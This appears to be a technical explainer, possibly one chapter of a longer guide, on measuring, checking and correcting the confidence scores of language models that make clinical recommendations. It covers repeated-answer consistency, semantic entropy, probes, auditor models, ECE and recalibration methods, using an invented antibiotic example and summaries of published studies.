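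Training raised the AUROC of the model's hedges from 0.50 to 0.73 on NQ-Open, a set of general-knowledge questions not used in training. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, while telling the untrained model to hedge gave 0.66. The trained model was still extremely overconfident on SimpleQA, with an expected calibration error of 0.755.

This kind of training also has a limit, because it teaches the model to match its wording to the consistency of its answers. If Qwen gave the same wrong dose ten times out of ten, it would learn to state that dose without a hedge. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues describe another method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which similarly aims to match the wording to the model's internal uncertainty. Its developers reported better-calibrated hedges. Neither method can remove errors that a model makes consistently,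 which are also hard for a clinician to notice.

### Hedges in AI-drafted notes

Clinicians' own habits make it even harder to decide how much hedging is correct. Zhou and colleagues studied these habits at University of California Health, where two commercial systems draft notes from the audio of outpatient visits and clinicians revise the drafts before signing them. The team compared drafts with final versions in 62,811 note sections, focusing on sentences that clinicians had reworded.

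About 90% of the sections had no hedging-related edit. When clinicians did change the hedging, they more often made the text less certain. They added hedging to reworded text that had none in 4,803 sections, and removed all hedging from reworded text in 3,135. By a count that considers whether each term signals certainty or doubt, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 more certain. The most common single swap, from "likely" to "possibly", occurred 71 times.

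Part of this increase probably comes from the clinicians writing more. In sections with any hedging, the reworded text grew from an average of about 13 words to about 20. The published totals imply about 5.5 hedging terms per 100 words before editing and 5.3 after, so the hedging did not become denser. Changes such as "likely" to "possibly" are better evidence of a real shift, because length can't explain them.

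The direction of the edits also varied between specialties. Zhou and colleagues scored each section by the hedging terms added and removed, with positive scores for a shift towards doubt. Among sections with such edits, the average score was +0.49 in dermatology and +0.34 in neurology, but −0.14 in urology and −0.26 in endocrinology. The team did not adjust for each specialty's mix of patients or for which company's system it used, so style may not explain all of the variation.

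No one also checked whether the edited notes were more accurate. A dermatologist who changes "likely" to "possibly" may have seen something in the examination that the recording could not capture, or may be following custom or seeking legal protection. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as medico-legal protection.

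A hospital might train its model on these edits because its records already contain thousands of them. The model would then learn each specialty's writing style along with any real information about doubt. If a gate scored the model's text with one fixed list of hedging phrases, it could flag more recommendations in dermatology than in endocrinology even if both sets were equally accurate.

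## Scoring by repeated answers, trained probes and second models

Some models return no token probabilities and hedge almost at random. A hospital that uses one can still ask it the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers can train a small classifier on the model's internal calculations. Hospitals can also train a separate model to predict when the first will be wrong.

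### Asking the same question ten times

Sample consistency turns agreement between answers into a score:

1. Send the question to the model ten times, in separate conversations, at a temperature above zero so that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of the same advice count together.
3. Divide the number of answers in the largest group by ten.

If eight of ten answers recommend nitrofurantoin for the bladder infection and two recommend ciprofloxacin, the score is 0.8, and the gate in the worked example flags the recommendation. The software should show the clinician an answer from the largest group, because the score is that group's share of the answers. If it showed the first answer instead, it would show ciprofloxacin one time in five, with the score calculated for nitrofurantoin.

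The score depends on which answers count as the same. Suppose four of the eight nitrofurantoin answers say five days and the other four say seven. Grouping by drug gives a score of 0.8, but grouping by the whole prescription gives 0.4, which is low enough for the gate to suppress the advice. It makes sense to separate answers only where the difference matters to the patient.

Ten answers are also a small sample. If a model recommends nitrofurantoin 80% of the time in the long run, the drug will appear at least nine times in about 38% of ten-answer batches. The gate would therefore show the recommendation for about 38% of patients with identical records and flag it for nearly all the others.

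More repeats reduce this noise, but they don't correct a mistake the model makes every time. If the record contains no kidney result and the model answers as if kidney function were normal, all ten answers may recommend nitrofurantoin, for a perfect score of 1.0. The ten answers are not independent opinions, because they come from the same training and record.

### Semantic entropy

The share of answers in the largest group doesn't reflect how the remaining answers are spread. Semantic entropy does, by applying the entropy formula used for token probabilities to the meaning groups, with each group's share of the answers replacing an option's probability. With natural logarithms, a split of eight and two has an entropy of 0.50, and a split of eight, one and one has an entropy of 0.64. With K set to 10, the formula that Hossain and colleagues use converts these values to confidence scores of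 0.78 and 0.72. Sample consistency is 0.8 for both splits.

This version, discrete semantic entropy, needs only the text of the answers. The full version calculates each group's probability from token probabilities, much as the probabilities of the three nitrofurantoin sentences added up to 0.90 in the earlier example.

*Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic entropy on 1,670 questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. GPT-4o answered each question ten times in short free text. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one.

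Specialists also judged the answers to 105 of the questions. On those, semantic entropy scored 0.97 and perplexity 0.57. Semantic entropy may have scored only 0.76 on the full set because of marking errors there, or the 105 questions may have been unusually easy to sort. The 0.76 figure is safer for planning because it comes from 1,670 questions.

The grouping succeeded for only 30% of the questions. Penny-Dimri and colleagues report that the scores were informative even when the grouping was incomplete. But if the software fails to recognise two wordings as the same advice, it counts agreement as disagreement, and a gate withholds recommendations that the model gave consistently.

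### Diagnosis and treatment compared

Confidence scores may not work equally well for diagnoses and treatments. An earlier comparison tested both on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. The questions came from 418 licensing-exam items with the answer options removed, 200 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 105 scenarios based on hospital patients. Physicians graded the answers.

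The researchers compared stated confidence, token probabilities and consistency across 15 sampled answers. To measure consistency, they had GPT-4 count how many answers matched the most common one. They also measured it by converting each answer to a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how similar the embeddings were.

For discrimination, sample consistency usually did best. The table gives the AUROC of the best consistency score for each model.

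| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The two exceptions were Llama 3's diagnoses, where stated confidence did better, and Llama 2's treatments, where token probabilities did better. Choosing the best of several versions after seeing the results also inflates the figures slightly. For three of the four models, the scores were less informative about treatment than about diagnosis, which is a problem for a gate on antibiotic recommendations.

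The methods ranked differently on calibration than on discrimination. The embedding method discriminated best overall, but its scores bunched between 0.8 and 1.0, probably because any two answers to the same clinical question have a lot in common. With the worked example's cut-offs, scores in that range would never suppress a recommendation. GPT-4's count of matching answers separated right from wrong answers slightly less well, but its scores were much closer to the observed accuracy. Stated confidence was consistently too high.

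The researchers checked calibration only for diagnosis, and only for scores with an AUROC of at least 0.7. A hospital could use the embedding method if it has past cases to recalibrate on, but would otherwise do better to count matching answers.

### Ultrasound cases with newer models

Those four models are now old. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each model looked at the images and a short clinical note, chose one of five answers and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. It did this 20 times per case.

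The team also devised a hybrid, the Top Weighted Score. For each answer option, it multiplies the share of responses that chose the option by the average confidence stated in those responses. The highest product is the case's score. If 12 of 20 responses choose option A with an average confidence of 80, the product for A is 0.6 × 80 = 48. If the other 8 choose B with an average confidence of 90, the product for B is 0.4 × 90 = 36, so the case's score is 48 out of 100.

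The table compares one stated rating, the share of the 20 responses that gave the most common answer, and the hybrid.

| Model | AUROC: stated | AUROC: share | AUROC: hybrid | ECE: stated | ECE: share | ECE: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
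| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

For Gemini, repeating the question turned a nearly useless score into a good one. For GPT-5, it improved discrimination only a little over a single rating, and for Claude, a single rating ranked answers slightly better than 20 responses did.

Han and colleagues emphasise that the hybrid was the only score significantly related to accuracy in all four models, but in GPT-4o it only narrowly reached significance, and the single rating narrowly missed it. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.51 to 0.75 for the hybrid and 0.49 to 0.70 for the single rating, where 0.5 is chance. The team also devised the hybrid after seeing these 94 cases and acknowledges that it needs testing on others.

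The hybrid's calibration error is lower partly because it multiplies two fractions, which gives a score no higher than either. These models were overconfident, so almost any method of lowering their scores would have helped. Recalibrating one stated rating against known cases might achieve much of the same improvement without 19 extra responses.

Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong. GPT-4o's most common answer was right in only 44 of the 94 cases. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error of 0.41 implies that this answer made up about 88% of its responses on average.

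Repeating requests also takes time. The scores stabilized after about ten responses, which took GPT-5 an average of 948 seconds (nearly 16 minutes), compared with 71 seconds for one. A hospital could send the ten requests at once and wait only for the slowest, but it would still pay for about 64,000 tokens per case instead of 6,300. GPT-4o took about a minute for ten responses, but its scores were the least useful. A hospital could repeat requests only for high-risk drugs during consultations, but for every patient when reviewing records overnight.

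### Which medicines to stop

*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o on real records from an emergency department in the north-eastern United States. Unlike quiz cases, these records don't come with a tidy description and a fixed list of answers. Deprescribing means stopping medicines whose risks outweigh their benefits. For each medicine, GPT-4o first checked which of 81 published criteria could apply, then used the patient's record to decide whether to recommend stopping it. The evaluation covered 626 medicines taken by 92 patients aged 65 or over.

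GPT-4o was good at finding relevant criteria but poor at applying them. Only 47% of its recommendations to stop a medicine were right. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of medicines suitable for stopping that the model found, was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then let the model defer its least confident decisions to a person. With stated confidence, F1 ranged from 0.58 to 0.69 depending on how many decisions it deferred. With five repeated answers, each weighted by its stated confidence, F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.73. Both ranges span 0.11, so the repeats seem to have improved the recommendations themselves, through the vote, more than they improved the choice of which ones to defer.

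This gain required deferring many decisions. Performance rose roughly linearly with the share of decisions deferred, so the errors were not concentrated in a small group of doubtful cases. The lowest confidence for any recommendation was 54.5%, so the gate in the worked example would not have suppressed any of them.

The errors help explain why. Just over half came from complex conditions in the criteria, and another 39% came from ambiguous cases, such as those with missing information. In one case, GPT-4o recommended stopping a thiazide, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salts, although it had no current salt levels for the patient. It relied on the patient's history of kidney disease, which did not meet the criterion, and a model can easily make the same assumption each of the five times it answers.

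### Probes of internal states

While a language model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, its hidden state, from which it then calculates the logits. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind is a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. A trained probe adds almost no time to each answer. But training requires answers already marked as correct or wrong, and access to hidden states usually requires an open-weight model.

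The guided-deferral system that Strong, Men and Noble (2025) present in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* uses a probe of a slightly different kind. It reads reports of spinal MRI scans and decides whether each of three types of narrowing is present at each of six levels of the lower spine. Its probe averages the hidden states over the whole answer, giving 5,120 numbers, and a small neural network converts them to the probability p that the narrowing is present. So the probe predicts the disorder and not the model's error. The system derives confidence from the distance between p and 0.5:

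confidence = 2 × |p − 0.5|

A p of 0.98 or 0.02 gives a confidence of 0.96, and a p of 0.50 gives 0. This score works because every question has a yes-or-no answer. For an open question such as which antibiotic to prescribe, the probe would need training on recommendations marked right or wrong.

Strong and colleagues trained the probe on 360 labelled questions and tested it on 540 others, using a 13-billion-parameter model tuned for the task. Accuracy on the cases the system kept, averaged over every possible deferral rate, was 0.997 with the probe and 0.988 with the probability the model generated as text. Before tuning, the figures were 0.995 and 0.897.

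About 95% of the answers were "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 0.95. The probe's advantage is therefore clearest for the untuned model, whose stated probabilities scored lower. The probe was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01 against 0.27 for the stated probability. On a version of ECE that gives more weight to the rarer high probabilities, the probe scored 0.08 and the stated probability scored 0.23.

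In a pilot, the system deferred its 30 least certain answers and kept the other 510, for a coverage of about 94%. Deferring so few cases could have raised accuracy over the whole set by at most 5.6 percentage points. With each deferred case, the system gave the model's best reason for and against the disorder, so these cases would count as flagged in a three-tier gate.

Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, answered the 30 questions. When participants disagreed with the model, they saw its reasoning and could change their answers. All twenty became more accurate, and on average they ended up more accurate than the model alone. They also changed their answers more readily when the model was right than when it was wrong.

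No comparison group saw only the model's answer, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the reasons and how much from learning that the model disagreed. Participants who made the same mistake as the model got no second chance. Radiologists might gain less from the help than non-specialists did.

### Auditor models

An auditor model predicts when another model will be wrong. It can work from the patient's data and the first model's output, so unlike a probe, it needs no access to hidden states. Its builders run the first model on cases with known outcomes, label each prediction right or wrong, and train the auditor to predict those labels. The rejection score that Unell and colleagues tested serves a similar purpose for a language model.

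Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, studied how clinical decisions change when an auditor model hides predictions flagged as likely to be wrong or highly uncertain. The predictions came from gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method for tabular data, and from an artificial "oracle" that looked up the right answer and returned it 95% of the time. None of the predictions came from a language model, and no clinicians took part.

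The simulation started from decisions in the records of emergency patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and in the MIMIC-IV emergency database. The model predicted death or transfer to intensive care in one task and a return to the emergency department within 30 days in the other. The simulated clinician always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted 20% of warnings about other patients. The clinician never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than the original decision implied.

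The table shows the AUROCs for gradient-boosted trees. The last column uses the best of three auditors.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | Both, all predictions shown | Both, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, MIMIC-IV | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, MIMIC-IV | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

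In triage, where the model outperformed the clinicians, suppression still produced better results than the clinician alone, but showing every prediction produced the best results. Suppression reduced performance more with the oracle. At Vanderbilt, it lowered the combined AUROC for triage from 0.941 to at most 0.842.

At discharge, the model was worse than the clinicians, and showing them all its predictions made their decisions worse. Suppressing some predictions prevented most of this decline, but it improved on the clinicians' unaided decisions only at Vanderbilt, and by just 0.009. One of the Vanderbilt auditors produced exactly the same results as clinicians working without the model, which suggests that it hid nearly every prediction that would have changed a decision.

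The first step is therefore to establish how the clinicians compare with the model. An auditor is most useful when the model is worse than the clinicians overall but better on some identifiable group of patients. The result also depends on the rules of the simulation. Brown and colleagues found much the same pattern when they varied the 20% acceptance rate, but they did not test what happens if the other rules are wrong.

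Another drawback is that the auditors were trained on the first model's errors on its own training data, where a model usually performs better than on new patients. Their training therefore omitted errors that appear only in new patients. One auditor also used the clinician's assessment as an input, so the clinician would have to record a judgement before the gate could show or withhold the prediction.

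A second language model can check an answer without such training, as in *CausalOdyssey*, but it may share the first model's gaps in knowledge, especially if both come from the same developer.

### Choosing between the methods

The table lists only the labelled data each method needs to produce a score. Whichever method a hospital chooses, it also needs labelled local cases to set and test the cut-offs.

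| Method | Access needed | Extra computation | Labelled data | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample consistency | Text of the answers | About 5 to 20 answers per case, plus grouping | None | High score for a repeated mistake |
| Semantic entropy | Text, or token probabilities for the full version | Same as sample consistency | None | Repeated mistakes, and faulty grouping by meaning |
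| Hybrid of agreement and stated confidence | Text and a stated rating | Same as sample consistency | None | High score for a mistake that is both repeated and confident |
| Trained probe | Hidden states | Very little after training | Hundreds of marked cases or more | Can fail when the model or task changes |
| Auditor model | Patient data and the first model's output | One further prediction per case | A record of the first model's right and wrong answers | Misses kinds of error absent from its training data |

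## Checking and correcting calibration

Whichever method produces the score, the hospital has to check how often recommendations with a given score are right. Those scored 0.90 might be right 90% of the time, or 75%, or 97%. The only way to know is to have experts mark a sample of them right or wrong.

The reviewers should not see the scores. The sample has to include suppressed recommendations, or the hospital will not learn how accurate those with low scores are. Low scores are often scarce, so it makes sense to grade the same number of recommendations from each score band and then weight each band's results by its share of the logs.

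### Drawing a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the scores against the results:

1. Sort the marked recommendations into bands by score.
2. Calculate the mean score and the share correct in each band.
3. Plot one point per band, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis.
4. Draw a diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the points of a perfectly calibrated score would lie.

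The points for the invented antibiotic model are (0.98, 0.95), (0.90, 0.85), (0.78, 0.75), (0.60, 0.55) and (0.40, 0.30). All five lie below the diagonal because the model is overconfident in every band.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that such a diagram does not show how many cases are in each band. The bottom point is furthest from the diagonal, but it represents only 80 recommendations, and a 95% confidence interval for the true share correct runs from about 21% to 41%. The score of 0.40 is just inside that range, so the gap could be due to chance. The top band has 400 recommendations and an interval of about 92% to 97%, which excludes 0.98. Its three-point gap is also more serious than it looks, because a score of 0.98 implies 8 errors in 400 and the panel found 20.

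### Calculating ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each band:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |share correct in b − mean score in b|

| Score | Recommendations | Mean score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and above | 400 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.012 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
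| 0.70 to 0.85 | 200 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Below 0.50 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.008 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.042. Guo and colleagues used 15 bands of equal width, and a different choice of bands can give a different ECE for the same scores. A very wide band can hide errors, because overconfidence at one end cancels underconfidence at the other.

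The Brier score needs no bands:

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ_i (s_i − y_i)²

Here s_i is the score of recommendation i, and y_i is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct recommendation scored 0.98 adds 0.0004 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9604. If every recommendation has its band's mean score, the Brier score is 0.131. Giving all 1,000 recommendations a score of 0.79 would raise it to 0.166.

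Replacing each band's score with its observed accuracy would reduce the ECE to zero, but the Brier score would fall only from 0.131 to 0.129. Nearly all of this model's Brier score comes from bands that contain both right and wrong recommendations, rather than from miscalibration.

### Errors that a pooled figure hides

Even when the overall ECE is only 0.042, error rates can differ widely between common and rare cases. Suppose 450 of the 600 shown recommendations concern common cases, with 18 errors, and the other 150 concern rare cases, with 32 errors. The error rates are 4% and 21%, so the pooled rate of 8.3% is too high for common cases and too low for rare ones.

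The mean score of the 600 recommendations is 0.953. If the mean is the same for common and rare cases, the model is slightly underconfident on common cases, where 96% of its recommendations are correct, and overconfident by almost 17 percentage points on rare ones. A correction fitted to all 600 would lower the mean score to 0.917, which would be 4 points too low for common cases and still 13 points too high for rare ones.

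With only 150 rare cases, the true error rate could plausibly be from 15% to 29%, but even 15% is far above 4%. Boie and colleagues found a threefold difference in ECE between specialties, so they recommend reporting ECE for each specialty. A hospital would have to plan for that before the review begins, because a random sample of 200 recommendations might include only a few from a small specialty.

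### Three ways to correct a score

Each of the following methods learns a correction from marked cases and applies it to new scores. The language model itself does not change.

**Temperature scaling** has one adjustable number, T, which divides the logits of lettered options. For a single score s, the software can divide the log-odds, z = log(s / (1 − s)), by T instead:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

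The fitting program finds the T that minimises the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is large when the model gave a low probability to what turned out to be true.

**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b, usually by the same criterion:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

Both formulas need a score strictly between 0 and 1. Ten identical answers give a sample-consistency score of exactly 1, so the builder would have to cap it first, for example at 0.99.

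**Isotonic regression** sorts the marked cases by score and finds the rising step function that best fits the results, without assuming a formula for the curve. Wherever a higher-scoring group has a lower share correct than the group below it, the procedure merges the two and gives both their combined average. If only 100 of the 200 recommendations between 0.70 and 0.85 had been correct, that band would have been 50% correct, below the 55% in the band beneath it. Isotonic regression would merge the two bands and give all 320 recommendations a score of 0.52.

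Fitting all three to the invented data, with each recommendation at its band's mean score, gives these results:

| Original score | Share correct | Temperature (T = 1.27) | Platt (a = 0.86, b = −0.18) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
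| ECE | | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0 |

Temperature scaling with T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. This lowers the high scores but raises the lowest from 0.40 to 0.42, even though only 30% of the recommendations with that score are correct. Platt scaling can also shift the whole curve down, which reduces the lowest score to 0.37.

The ECE of zero after isotonic correction was calculated on the same cases used to fit the correction, so it doesn't show that the correction works on new cases. The fair test is to fit the correction on one part of the marked cases and calculate the ECE on the rest.

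### How much data, and what goes wrong with too little

Fitting a single temperature needs the least data, but with 200 marked cases like these, the corrected top score would fall between 0.93 and 0.97 only about two times in three. Platt scaling needs somewhat more data because it estimates a second number, and the sample must contain enough errors. With only three errors, one mistaken label among the high scores can noticeably change the fitted curve.

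Isotonic regression needs far more marked cases, because it estimates each part of the scale almost separately. When accuracy is around 80%, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 marked cases for one score band, or 1,250 for five. With fewer, the fitted step function reflects chance patterns in the sample. If the 15 highest-scoring cases all happen to be correct, isotonic regression gives every future recommendation in that range a score of 1.0.

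Guo and colleagues tested several corrections on image and document classifiers, fitting each on held-out data, and found that simple ones usually worked best. For one image classifier with 100 categories, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling that here had thousands of parameters, raised the ECE to 25.5%. On a set of news articles where the ECE was already below 1%, most of the corrections made it slightly worse.

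Those classifiers are old, and clinical scores from language models can be distributed differently. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* reports that the language models' raw probabilities for sepsis, gastric cancer and leukaemia were nearly all close to 0 or 1. Correction greatly improved the Brier scores. But Platt scaling squeezed the probabilities into a narrow range, and on two of the three datasets its scores were less useful than the raw ones for making decisions across the clinically relevant cut-offs. Isotonic regression and beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve than Platt scaling, did better. A hospital therefore has some reason to try more than one method and to check where the corrected scores fall as well as the ECE.

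### Why correction leaves the ranking alone

A strictly increasing correction keeps the recommendations in the same order by score. AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays at about 0.80 for the invented model.

Correcting the scores also doesn't let the gate select any set of recommendations that it couldn't select before. The Platt curve above turns a raw score of 0.85 into 0.79, so a cut-off of 0.79 on the corrected scores accepts the same recommendations as a cut-off of 0.85 on the raw scores, with the same 50 errors. If the hospital keeps the cut-off at 0.85 after correction, the gate only becomes stricter, as it did when Hossain and colleagues applied temperature scaling.

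Some recalibration methods can slightly change how cases are ranked. Isotonic regression creates ties where it merges groups, which can lower the AUROC slightly. Temperature scaling applied to several options can also reorder some questions, because the top probability depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) shows that a low ECE can be of little use. Mariya gave 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions to two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, the second of which was extended for Arabic. She repeatedly fitted a temperature on half of a question set and tested it on the other half.

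| Model and language | Correct | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.65 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.60 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.58 |

One temperature removed between 82% and 93% of the calibration error. Jais on Arabic ended with an ECE as low as the invented model's, but 98% of its corrected scores fell into two narrow bands around 0.27 to 0.35. They were well calibrated because the model was right about 31% of the time and the scores nearly all said so. A gate with a suppress cut-off of 0.50 would withhold practically everything. (The two sets of questions differ in subject and level, so Mariya does not attribute the gap between English and Arabic to language.)

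The correction would still have prevented harm. Before the correction, Qwen gave 68.9% of the English questions a confidence above 0.99, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. The gate in the worked example would have shown all of those answers without a warning. After the correction, Qwen's scores ranged from roughly 0.27 to 0.83, so the gate would have shown almost nothing.

A similar pattern appears with medical images. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a method that cut one medical model's average ECE from 44% to 26%. The paper also reports that the model's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.55, which is still close to chance.

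### When a gate needs calibrated scores

A hospital can set a usable cut-off on a badly calibrated score if it bases the cut-off on observed errors. Suppose it will tolerate errors in up to 10% of the recommendations it shows. In the invented data, the error rate is 5% if it shows only the top band, 8.3% if it shows the top two, and 12.5% if it shows the top three, so it would set the cut-off at 0.85 to include the top two. If every score were half as large, the hospital would set the cut-off at 0.425 by the same procedure and show the same 600 recommendations.

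When Mariya kept only the fifth of English questions where Qwen had the largest margin between its top two options, the error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%. This selection works without temperature correction. The corrected scores may have been too low for these answers, since they were at most around 0.83 while about 90% of the answers were right.

Calibration becomes necessary when someone uses the score as a probability. If a hospital weighs the consequences of error and decides to show only advice with at least an 85% chance of being right, advice scored 0.85 has to be right 85% of the time. Calibration is also necessary if the screen displays the score. A clinician who reads "98%" expects one error in 50, but the true rate in the top band of the invented example is one in 20.

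A cut-off can be carried from one model to another only if both models' scores are calibrated. If the hospital has calibrated both on its own labelled cases, a score of 0.85 means the same thing for each, although one model may reach it far more often. A correction fitted at one site or on one model version may not hold for another.

### Biomedical tasks before and after correction

De Oliveira, Garber and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness*, measured the calibration of nine language models on a wider range of medical text than exam questions. They used the 13 datasets of BLURB, a biomedical benchmark that covers six kinds of task, such as extracting the population and treatment from a trial report. They measured confidence by the model's stated rating, the agreement between its repeated answers, or a hybrid of both.

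Flex-ECE adapts expected calibration error (ECE) to tasks where answers are often partly right by giving partial credit. Suppose ten answers all have a confidence score of 0.8, and six are fully right and four are half right. Ordinary ECE counts only the six as correct, so accuracy is 60% and the gap is 0.2. Flex-ECE gives the other four half credit, which raises the average to 0.8 and removes the gap.

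Even with partial credit, the uncorrected scores were poorly calibrated. The mean error ranged from 23.9% to 46.6% depending on the task, and the best-calibrated model overall, Medicine-Llama3-8B, averaged 29.8%. Agreement between repeated answers had a mean error of 27.3%, compared with 42.0% for stated confidence and 44.2% for the hybrid of the two. Combining the two signals does not reliably help, since the hybrid had the highest error here but the hybrid that Han and colleagues tested on ultrasound cases had the lowest calibration error of their three scores.

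De Oliveira and colleagues then applied isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces every score in a band with the share correct in that band. The best mean errors after correction were between 0.1% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that miscalibration is easy to repair when marked examples of the same task are available, but much weaker evidence that the repaired scores would work well for gating recommendations.

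### Correcting each specialty or patient group

Correcting each group separately can lower one group's scores while leaving the other's about the same, which a single correction cannot do. In the invented example, it would lower the rare cases' mean score from 0.953 to about 0.79 and leave the common cases at about 0.96. If all 150 rare cases then fell below 0.85 and all 450 common ones stayed above it, the gate would show 450 recommendations with 18 errors. Selective risk would fall from 8.3% to 4%, and coverage from 60% to 45%. However, 118 more correct recommendations would carry a warning.

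The correction improves the ranking here because it uses the rarity of the case, which the original score did not reflect. The hospital must be able to recognise a rare case from the record before anyone knows whether the recommendation is right.

A single temperature cannot correct miscalibration that is concentrated in particular groups. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine, a classifier of abusive comments with an overall expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.013. Its remaining miscalibration was concentrated in comments that mentioned particular identity groups. The best-fitting temperature was 1.0, which leaves the classifier's confidence scores unchanged.

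Separate corrections for each group can conflict when groups overlap, as with a pregnant patient who has kidney disease. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) uses multicalibration for this reason. The basic procedure finds a group and score band in which the average score differs from the observed accuracy, shifts those scores, and repeats until no large gap remains. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) forms the groups by clustering similar prompts or by having a model label them, which could help a hospital whose records do not sort questions by type. Adding groups leaves fewer marked cases in each, which makes it easier to fit a correction to noise.

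*CURA* (2026) fine-tunes a clinical language model, without using named groups, so that its uncertainty about a patient matches the level of risk among patients with similar notes. On prediction tasks from MIMIC-IV, this improved calibration and reduced false reassurance about high-risk patients, while discrimination stayed the same or improved slightly. However, these models predict what will happen to a patient, whereas a gate needs the probability that a recommendation is correct.

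Better calibration within each patient group does not make a model equally reliable across groups. *KAISEN* (2026) audited conventional risk models for differences in error rates between patient groups, including those defined by insurance. Platt scaling by insurance group widened the difference from 0.602 to 0.681 on a diabetes task and narrowed it slightly, from 0.443 to 0.411, on a sepsis task. Over all the runs, it had no clear average effect. Choosing cut-offs to reduce the difference lowered it to 0.347 on the diabetes task and 0.157 on the sepsis task.

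Little evidence of this kind exists yet for language-model recommendations. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes calibration by subgroup as a prerequisite for clinical use and its absence as the most important gap in the paper's own evaluation.

### Who decides what is correct

All these calculations treat the panel's verdicts as the truth. According to the scoping review *Large language models in healthcare*, studies usually judge correctness by an answer key, a scoring rubric or expert review. Answer keys can be wrong. Mariya removed 31 Arabic questions whose recorded answer was not a valid option or pointed to an empty one, but such a check cannot detect a recorded answer that is plausible but wrong. Boie and colleagues suggest that ambiguous reference answers may be one reason the models seemed overconfident in social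 and preventive medicine.

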